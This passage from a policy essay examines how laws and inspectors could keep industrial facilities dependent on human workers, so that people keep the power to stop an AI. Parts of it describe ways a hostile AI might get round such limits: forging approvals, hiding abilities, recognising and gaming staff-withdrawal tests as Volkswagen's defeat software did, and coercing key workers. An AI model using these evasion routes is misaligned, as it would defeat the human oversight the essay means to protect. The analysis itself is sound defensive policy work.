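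The commissions also left out ports, quarries and warehouses, where they thought workplace safety law was sufficient, though these are some of the places where a limit would matter most.

### Drones, weapons and ships

EU drone rules define an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone with very advanced software is therefore not flying autonomously if its pilot has a working stop button. A much simpler drone that follows a fixed route might be flying autonomously if its radio link were switched off.

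The 2023 edition of the US defense department's directive on autonomous weapons takes nearly the opposite approach. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

The IMO used four degrees of ship autonomy in a review of its treaties that it finished in 2021. At the first degree, a crew runs a partly automated ship. At the second and third, people control the ship from elsewhere, with a crew on board at the second and none at the third. At the fourth, the ship's operating system makes decisions by itself. A ship without a crew has nobody to repair its engine at sea, but the fourth degree doesn't specify whether anyone is on board. A ship that navigates itself could therefore be at the highest degree even with six engineers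 on board.

| Rule | What makes the machine autonomous | Effect of adding a person who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| British self-driving test | It can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it | None, if the vehicle could manage without that person |
| EU drone rules | The remote pilot is unable to intervene | The flight is no longer autonomous |
| US weapons directive | It can select and engage targets without further intervention | None |
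| IMO's fourth degree | The ship's operating system makes the decisions | Not specified |

The last column matters because the easiest way to evade a limit is to give a person a nominal role. This would work under the EU drone definition but not under the American weapons definition.

All four definitions concern capability or control, and none depends on who maintains the machine. An older British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, comes closest to a test of need. Under that law, a vehicle drives itself if nobody is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored", but this covers only the need for supervision. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart recommended that a licensed operator should, in most cases, maintain each vehicle that has nobody in charge on board. The operator would be responsible for the repairs, but that duty does not imply that a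 person has to do them.

### American bills on AI traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also relies on capability. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the version unveiled in September covers AI that exceeds human ability or could bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

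The bill would also ban any AI system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two: the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

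None of these five traits concerns robots, repair or supply. An AI with all five could still depend on tens of millions of people, while a chain of specialized machines like the one Drexler describes could need almost no people despite having none of the traits. The wording about disempowerment comes closer, but an AI might be able to take over without being self-sufficient, as Cotra argues.

Two other bills mention self-replication. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a federal testing program, and its text on congress.wiki lists "self-replication capabilities" among the findings for a later report to Congress. *S. 2938*, a summary of the same bill, says the program would also assess systems able to operate autonomously for long periods. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a research program to monitor AI for self-preservation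 and self-replication, among other things. The context in both bills suggests that self-replication means software copying itself rather than factories building factories.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. It would block a new data center with a full human crew but would not prevent the owner of an existing one from replacing its technicians with robots.

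### Two model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations, and the numbers in them are placeholders. The capability clause borrows the British ideas of control and monitoring, and adapts the American phrase about easy modification:

> This law applies to any set of machines that can do its intended task for 24 hours without a person controlling or monitoring it, or could do so after only a software change.

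The dependency clause concerns the facility as a whole:

> This law applies to any facility that would keep at least half its normal output for 90 days if everyone who operates, supervises or maintains its machines stopped work, wherever those people are.

The table applies both clauses to four cases as they stand today.

| Case | Capability clause | Dependency clause |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleet with remote help | Applies, because remote staff answer requests but don't monitor the cars | Doesn't apply, because the cars would soon need charging, cleaning or rescue |
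| Driverless mine | Probably applies to the trucks and drills, but not to excavators with people in them | Doesn't apply, because nobody would load the trucks |
| Data center with a small night crew | Applies, because the servers can compute overnight with nobody watching | Probably applies, because most servers would outlast the 90 days |
| Factory where robots build robots | Applies to cells that can run unmanned for days | Probably doesn't apply, because the longest unattended runs last 30 days and may cover only machining |

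The capability clause applies to at least part of every case, including the mine, where hundreds of people work. It would also cover a steam boiler that can run for 72 hours without a visit. Drafters could narrow the clause by also requiring that the machines can repair one another, but then it would probably apply to none of the four cases.

The dependency clause gives its most surprising result for the data center, which needs technicians but could probably run without them for the 90 days the clause covers. If 2 percent of servers failed for good each month, about 94 percent would still work after 90 days. At 5 percent a month, about 86 percent would. Cooling failure is a greater danger, but in the earlier example of five pumps, one of them spare, the chance of losing two within 90 days is only about 2 percent.

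That result depends on leaving suppliers out, because the clause assumes that grid power and deliveries continue. If it assumed that the grid's crews and the fuel drivers stopped work too, the data center would probably lose power well within 90 days and the clause would not apply. Almost any facility would then fall outside the limit until power stations could run without people, which might be too late for the limit to be useful. Leaving suppliers out has the opposite fault, because it treats a site as self-sufficient when thousands of people elsewhere keep it running.

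### The case for looking at capability

A capability-based limit can take effect before anyone loses a job. A regulator could examine a new repair robot before its maker sells any, while human mechanics still do all the work. The result of the examination would stay the same if the buyer later hired or dismissed people.

A regulator would have to observe an ability the company wants to hide. Testing can prove that a machine can do something, but not that it can't. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart recommended new criminal offences for companies that mislead regulators or conceal safety-relevant information, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or suffers serious injury. An offence of concealing a machine's abilities would also help, because a company's engineers usually know more than an inspector can find out, but it would not help if the engineers had never tried the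 task. The regulator would also have to predict what the machine could do "after a change of software alone", when that software may not exist yet.

Lawmakers sometimes avoid this difficulty by listing visible features. The 1994 US assault weapons ban named particular models and features, such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers removed enough features to sell very similar rifles. If a law restricted robot hands with five fingers, manufacturers would soon make robots with four-fingered hands.

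A law based on capability can also restrict useful machines too early. Reason argues that the superintelligence bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in September that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If that description is right, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now.

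This objection is strong against a threshold set at abilities already in wide use, but weaker against capability thresholds in general. Sanders and Casar also want a pause on advanced AI, so they may not mind how much their definition covers. A limit on physical autonomy would have different aims, and if it covered ordinary boilers and driverless trucks, it would lose support without protecting much. If it applied only to machines that can repair one another, it would exempt those boilers and trucks and still take effect before machines replaced the mechanics.

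### The case for looking at dependence

A limit based on what machines need from people comes closer to the safeguard's purpose of preserving people's ability to stop an AI by withdrawing their work. It would let companies use very capable machines as long as many people remained necessary. It would also cover a chain of simple machines if the chain could keep running without people.

But a definition based on dependency still requires some test of capability. Suppose a data center employs ten technicians and keeps ten repair robots switched off in a storeroom. If the law considers only the work that people actually do, the site counts as dependent on them, and its owner can keep the robots ready indefinitely. If the law considers whether anything else could do that work, an inspector has to find out what the robots can do.

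An owner can also fake a need for people, for example by programming a production line to wait for a button press. A subtler way to increase the need is to let equipment become unreliable. A factory whose machines jam every hour needs people more than a well-maintained one does, so a law based on that need would reward the owner for neglecting repairs.

Changes elsewhere could put an owner over the threshold without warning. Suppose a mine would halt within a month if its tire fitters left. If a supplier then starts leasing robots that change tires, the mine no longer needs its fitters on the stricter reading, even though it still employs them all and has bought nothing. Courts would probably be reluctant to punish an owner for that. The law could count only machines that the owner has installed or has a contract to use, but an AI in control of the mine's accounts could sign such a contract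 in minutes.

The last difficulty is that staffing reports can arrive too late. If companies report their staffing each January, an owner could install repair robots in February, dismiss 200 mechanics in March and report the change ten months later. By then many of the mechanics would have other jobs, and some of their knowledge of the site would be lost. The regulator could order the owner to hire people again, but it could not quickly restore a skilled crew. A capability-based rule would have applied in February, while the mechanics still worked there.

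The two approaches fail at different times, which is a reason to use both. The law could use a capability test for notification, requiring a company to tell the regulator when it installs machines that can repair one another. The limit could then depend on how much human work the facility still needed. Few owners of boilers or robotaxis would have to file anything, and the regulator would not have to wait a year to discover each change from payroll records.

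### Reserving work for people

A legislature could also create dependence on people, instead of measuring it, by requiring that people do a certain task or make a certain part. Germany already does something similar by defining remote driving as the work of a natural person. A law could allow only licensed electricians to repair a data center's switchgear, or only factories with human crews to make a robot's motor controllers. Owners who had to keep those workers would have no need to pretend that they depended on people.

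A serious objection to reserving a task for people is that the rule adds nothing when machines can't do the task anyway. If machines can do it, the rule binds only an owner who obeys the law. A hostile AI would have its robots do the task, and people would lose their leverage in the situation the law was meant for.

The objection leaves out the difference between what machines could do in principle and what the machines on a particular site are ready to do. To repair switchgear, a robot needs suitable hands, insulated tools, practice and access to the room. A company barred from using robots for this work has little reason to buy or train them for it. Cotra makes the same point about robots in power plants.

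How long an AI would need to take over a task reserved for people depends on which robots are already in the building. If general-purpose humanoids change servers there, an AI might quickly use manuals and trial and error to teach them to repair switchgear. If the only robots are arms bolted to a production line, the AI would first have to obtain others. Reserving a task for people therefore protects more if the law also bans robots physically able to do it from the site. That would cost owners more, because they could not use those robots for permitted work either.

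Approval would be the weakest task for the law to reserve for people. If robots may repair a server only after a person signs a digital order, an AI could forge the signature or deceive the signer. Physical work is harder to fake, because broken switchgear won't work until someone or something repairs it.

Reserving a part is weak in a different way, because owners can stockpile it. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each need a new motor controller every two years on average would use about 5,000 a year. A stock of 20,000 would keep the fleet running for four years after the human factory stopped. For the spares to run out within 90 days, the law would have to cap the stock at about 1,200, and inspectors would have to count spares held by dealers and subsidiaries as well. Even then, robots could take working controllers from idle machines.

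An AI might also redesign the robots to avoid the reserved part. Simpler machines are easier to supply, as the NASA team found, and a hostile AI might accept slower or clumsier robots if it could make them without people. The best part to reserve would be one with no crude substitute, such as an advanced chip. But parts like that tend to come from a few specialized factories, so an AI could more easily coerce the small, concentrated workforce that makes them. Electrical repair workers would be harder to coerce because there are many of them in many places, but a robot might learn their work sooner. A law that reserved several different tasks and parts would be harder to defeat than one that reserved only one.

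Employers would object to the cost of reserving jobs for people, and to the bargaining power this would give those workers. Some of these jobs would also be dangerous, as offshore work can be, and a robot could do them without putting anyone at risk.

Even where machines had learned to do the work, the rule would still make violations easier to identify. If robots may never repair switchgear, a single video of a robot doing so is evidence of a violation, and an inspector doesn't have to decide how autonomous the site is. A cautious AI might hide the ability until it no longer had reason to obey the law. But a company that broke the rule to save money would reveal the ability earlier, probably while it still employed people who could take the work back.

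## How could an inspector check that a facility depends on people?

To show that a whole facility still depends on people, an inspector has to show what would happen if they left. That is harder than showing that an owner broke a rule reserving a repair for people, which a single video can do. An inspector could examine the designs of machines before companies sell them, compare a site's records with one another, or send the staff away and see whether the facility keeps running.

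### Approving a design before sale

The newest example of type approval, in which one approval covers every unit of a design, is UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems. A UN forum on vehicle rules approved the text on June 24, 2026, in two votes reported by CTV News. Parties to a 1958 agreement, which lets a vehicle approved in one country go on sale in the others without further checks, backed it unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the United States and China, adopted the same requirements under a 1998 agreement that doesn't make one country's approval valid in the others. Each of these countries decides how much of the requirements to write into its own rules, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

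The regulation has not yet taken effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected date as about a month after the vote, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement (at least 13) object.

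According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on the company's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The EU already approves driverless vehicles in a similar way. The table draws on the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026.

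| Stage | What happens | What it could reveal about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before sale | The authority tries selected functions on a track, checks the vehicle on real roads, simulates faults and checks critical situations such as the absence of the remote operator | Whether the vehicle stays safe without remote help |
| Audit | The authority spot-checks the safety analysis and audits the manufacturer's safety management, for a certificate that lasts up to three years | Whether the company has planned for lost connections and missed maintenance |
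| Monitoring after sale | The manufacturer reports serious collisions at once and some other problems within a month; yearly totals cover repair problems and remote help after major failures | How often people deal with the worst failures |

The closest existing practice to withdrawing a facility's staff is taking away an automated vehicle's remote operator. But a vehicle can pass that test by pulling over and waiting indefinitely, because the aim is safety. UN negotiators may look more closely at the loss of remote support. A British working paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests possible new requirements for how a driving system should perform when expected support doesn't arrive.

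The yearly reports would be more useful if they also covered routine help. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organization, wants US companies to state in each incident report whether anyone used remote assistance, and to report miles driven so that regulators can calculate rates. It also warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if nobody independent assesses them. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that EU authorities must keep checking after approval, including by testing samples from production. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator looks for problems mainly in later reports.

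Type approval suits robots made in many identical copies. If it cost $2 million to test a humanoid thoroughly, a maker of 10,000 units would pay $200 per robot for testing. An authority could dismantle one unit, find out whether that model can replace another robot's joints, and apply the result to every unit. The approval could also limit how many robots are allowed. An EU scheme introduced in 2022 exempted driverless vehicles from certain rules only if no more than 1,500 of each type were registered per year, according to the European Union.

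A chemical plant has no identical copies, so its owner would have to pay for the whole test, and nobody could take the plant apart. EU law has a procedure for approving vehicles individually, which manufacturers can use for prototypes (European Union, 2024). This is a better model for plants. Even for robots, approval would cover only what the machine can do, not who repairs it once it is in use, so somebody would still have to inspect the site.

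Approval also becomes harder when one company builds the robot's body and another supplies its software. A second British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs considers approving driving systems separately from vehicles, and includes withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the problems. Older designs also need a deadline for compliance. China's new driving standard gives them until July 2028, a year longer than new designs, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

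### Reading the records

Most human work at a site leaves several records, and an owner who wanted to stay below a limit on autonomy would have reason to inflate all of them.

| Record | What it can reveal | How an owner could pad it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Who works there, in what job and for how many hours | Pay people who have nothing necessary to do | Tax filings and private interviews |
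| Access logs | Who entered which area, and for how long | Have people badge in and wait in a break room | Camera footage |
| Maintenance tickets | What broke and who fixed it | Invent faults, or split one repair into ten | The machines' own logs of stops and restarts |
| Spare parts | How much physical repair took place | Replace good parts | Suppliers' invoices and the old parts |
| Remote-login traffic | When distant staff connected, and whether they sent commands | Leave sessions open, or let software send the commands | Rosters and payroll at the operators' office |

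Suppose a factory reports 60 mechanics. If each works five days a week, about 43 should be there each day, but the gate log shows only 20 entering the machine hall. Their tickets for the month list 400 replaced motors, but the storeroom issued only 90, which matches the supplier's invoices. At least 310 of the replacements therefore didn't happen as described. The repair robots' logs account for 70 of the other 90, so people probably replaced about 20 motors, which an inspector could find only by comparing the records.

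Cross-checks work best when outsiders hold some of the records. A manager can rewrite the factory's own tickets alone, but would need accomplices to change a supplier's invoices or a tax office's files. A site can also destroy its records, as Volkswagen did with documents related to its cheating on emissions tests, according to the Department of Justice. To guard against this, a law could require sites to send copies of their logs to the regulator every day.

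Even accurate records of the work people did can't show that a site needed people to do it, because repair robots switched off in a storeroom might have been able to do the same work.

### Sending the staff away

A staff-withdrawal test would directly check whether a facility depends on people. Nobody seems to have published a procedure for one, so the design below draws on existing practice, mainly the EU's check on absent remote operators and the trials that ships and boilers undergo before people may leave them unattended.

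1. For a month beforehand, inspectors record the site's normal output, staffing and stocks.
2. Everyone who operates, supervises or maintains the machines leaves, including contractors. A small safety crew stays outside the machine hall. It may stop machines but not restart them.
3. Remote staff log off, and an inspector sits in their office. The data connection stays on, because the machines' software may run elsewhere, and cutting it could stop them for a reason that has nothing to do with people.
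4. Power, water and deliveries continue, but no person unloads a truck. The labor of suppliers has to be traced on paper, since nobody can send a national grid's crews home for a test.
5. Spare parts and materials start at their average level for the past year. An owner who wanted the site to look dependent might otherwise empty the storeroom the night before.
6. The owner switches on every robot on the site, including any in storage, and may not change the software after receiving notice of the test.
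7. The test ends when output has stayed below half its normal level for a full day, or after a fixed maximum such as 14 days.
8. Independent engineers watch through cameras and data feeds that they can read but not alter. They stop the test at once if a temperature, pressure or gas reading passes a limit set in advance.

Inspectors would record three durations. The time to a safe stop ends when the first production line shuts itself down in a controlled way. The time to loss of output ends when the site produces less than half its normal amount. The time to damage ends when a part is so badly broken or worn that the machine can't run again until a person repairs it.

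The time to damage matters most for the safeguard, because a machine that stops undamaged can start again on command, as a boiler can after its timer shuts it off. But few owners would let inspectors wait for their machines to break, so engineers would usually have to estimate this time from signs of wear, such as a bearing that vibrates more each day.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A factory has four production lines that each make 250 gearboxes a day, or 1,000 in total.

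| Time since the staff left | What happens | Daily output afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (safe stop) | Line 1 halts because nobody acknowledges an alarm | 750 |
| 3 days | Line 2 halts because its scrap bin is full | 500 |
| 6 days (loss of output) | Line 3 halts because a dropped part blocks the conveyor | 250 |
| 7 days | The test ends | |
| About 40 days (damage, estimated) | A bearing on line 4 would seize | |

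The factory makes about 4,050 gearboxes in the week instead of 7,000. At a profit of $100 each, the test costs the owner about $295,000.

On these figures the factory seems to need people within a week. Before any mechanic returns, the inspectors let in one office worker. The worker acknowledges the alarm, empties the bin and picks up the dropped part, and within half an hour all four lines are running. The six-day figure therefore measured how long the factory could run without a little unskilled work, which an AI could talk almost anyone through. The factory may not need a skilled mechanic until about day 40. Letting people back one job at a time takes only a few extra hours, and a regulator would learn more from it than from the stoppage.

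### Strikes, evacuations and lockdowns

Outside any experiment, strikes and lockouts have already emptied many workplaces, though seldom completely. In the autumn of 2019, nearly 50,000 General Motors workers in the United States went on strike for 40 days. The company estimated that it lost production of about 300,000 vehicles, or 7,500 a day. When ExxonMobil locked about 650 workers out of its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, for ten months from May 2021, the refinery kept operating.

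Managers and temporary workers ran the refinery, so this case does not show that it could run without people. A strike or lockout removes particular people, and the owner looks for others to replace them. It therefore measures how easily other humans can replace the staff, which affects the workers' leverage, whereas a withdrawal test would measure how much the facility depends on having any people at all.

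Evacuations, by contrast, can make a facility look more dependent on people than it is. Before Hurricane Ida in August 2021, oil companies evacuated nearly 300 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, and more than 95 percent of the region's offshore oil production stopped. Crews generally shut in the wells as a precaution before they leave, so an inspector can infer little from that figure about how long the platforms could have kept producing.

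The lockdowns of 2020 give only limited evidence of how much each industry depends on people on site. In the Federal Reserve's first estimate for April 2020, US manufacturing output fell by nearly 14 percent in a month, and output of motor vehicles and parts by more than 70 percent, while output from electric and gas utilities fell by only about 1 percent. But part of the fall in manufacturing came from customers buying less, and power companies kept their essential crews at work. New York's grid operator housed control-room staff on site to protect them from the virus. Data centers mostly kept running too, but federal guidance listed their technicians as essential workers, so the lockdowns didn't test whether the sites needed them. Microsoft's sealed data center on the seabed is better evidence, because nobody could go in.

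Events that keep staff away are informative mainly when a site keeps producing and nobody has replaced the missing workers. An owner has no time to prepare for a sudden evacuation and usually wants to keep selling, so a long run without staff is good evidence that the site can operate without them. A regulator could require owners to keep the machines' logs from every strike, storm and holiday closure.

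### The car that recognized its test

The same asymmetry is the main weakness of a staff-withdrawal test. The test can prove that a factory is able to run for 14 days without people, but it can't prove that a factory needs them. If the factory stops after five hours, it may have been unable to continue, or its owner may have arranged for it to stop.

Volkswagen is the best-documented case of a product built to behave differently under test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software identified a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according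 to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These readings matched the federal test procedure precisely, so the software could detect a test without an outside signal.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by comparing test results with emissions on the road. An inspector could similarly compare how a factory runs during a test with how it runs on ordinary nights. If line 1 restarted by itself after 200 alarms on ordinary nights but waited for a person during the test, the owner would have to explain why.

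A factory could detect a staff-withdrawal test much more easily than a Volkswagen could detect an emissions test, because every badge reader and workstation would become inactive at once. AI models can also recognize when they are being evaluated. Evidence of cheating might be harder to find afterward, too. Investigators could examine the software Volkswagen used to cheat, but an AI model that had learned to stop when people left might contain no line of code for that behavior. Some new driving systems use a single AI model for the whole task, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' listing, Japan's paper on such systems warns that their decisions are hard to inspect and sometimes hard to reproduce.

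### Making cheating harder

Surprise tests would help, but they would have to be small, because nobody can safely empty a chemical plant without warning. An inspector could arrive unannounced and ask the staff of a single line to step back for four hours, then repeat this on different lines through the year. Varying the procedure also matters. After Volkswagen's cheating software was discovered, the US regulator told carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

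A regulator could give a team of independent engineers control of the site during the test and pay them more the longer the machines ran. The team would look for idle robots, remove pointless confirmation steps and change settings the owner had chosen badly. This would replace the owner's incentive to fail with an incentive to succeed, so the result would be closer to what the facility could do. The test would still miss abilities that depend on software the team didn't have, and the team would have little reason to try hard if the owner chose and paid them.

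Employees may know about a hidden mode that lets the facility run without people, even if no outsider would find it. Rewards can persuade them to report it. In 2021 the US road-safety agency paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall faulty engines. But people whose jobs exist only to make the facility look dependent on them would make poor informants, because their wages depend on the deception. The robot engineers would be better informants, but there may be only a handful of them, so the law would have to protect their identities.

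Penalties need to allow for the chance that nobody finds out. Cheating pays when:

gain from cheating > chance of getting caught × penalty

If an owner could save $100 million by cheating and had a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties for cheating on emissions tests, or about $7,000 for each of nearly 600,000 cars. But the scheme had lasted a decade, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. A penalty ten years later would not bring back workers who had moved on, and no fine would deter a hostile AI that already controlled the site.

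### The cost and danger of testing

The invented gearbox factory lost $295,000 in a week and needed half an hour to recover. The damage would be much worse at other sites. A glass furnace can be ruined if it cools, and a data center that loses cooling could damage customers' servers and interrupt services that hospitals use. Inspectors could limit the damage by testing one hall or one production line and examining the rest through records. But they would then miss faults that affect the whole site, such as a failure in a shared power supply.

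The safety crew at a chemical plant might have to be large and highly skilled, and each time it intervened, the inspectors would have to judge whether the plant would otherwise have shut down safely or exploded. For the most dangerous plants, a simulation or a paper walk-through may be the only acceptable test, even though the owner would probably supply much of the data.

A withdrawal test also produces a list of every task for which the site still needs people, in the order their absence stopped production. A regulator wants this list, but an engineer would need the same list to automate those tasks. In the gearbox factory, installing an automatic bin and a better conveyor guard before the next inspection would prevent two of the three stoppages. The regulator could keep the detailed results confidential, but the owner's machines would have recorded most of them.
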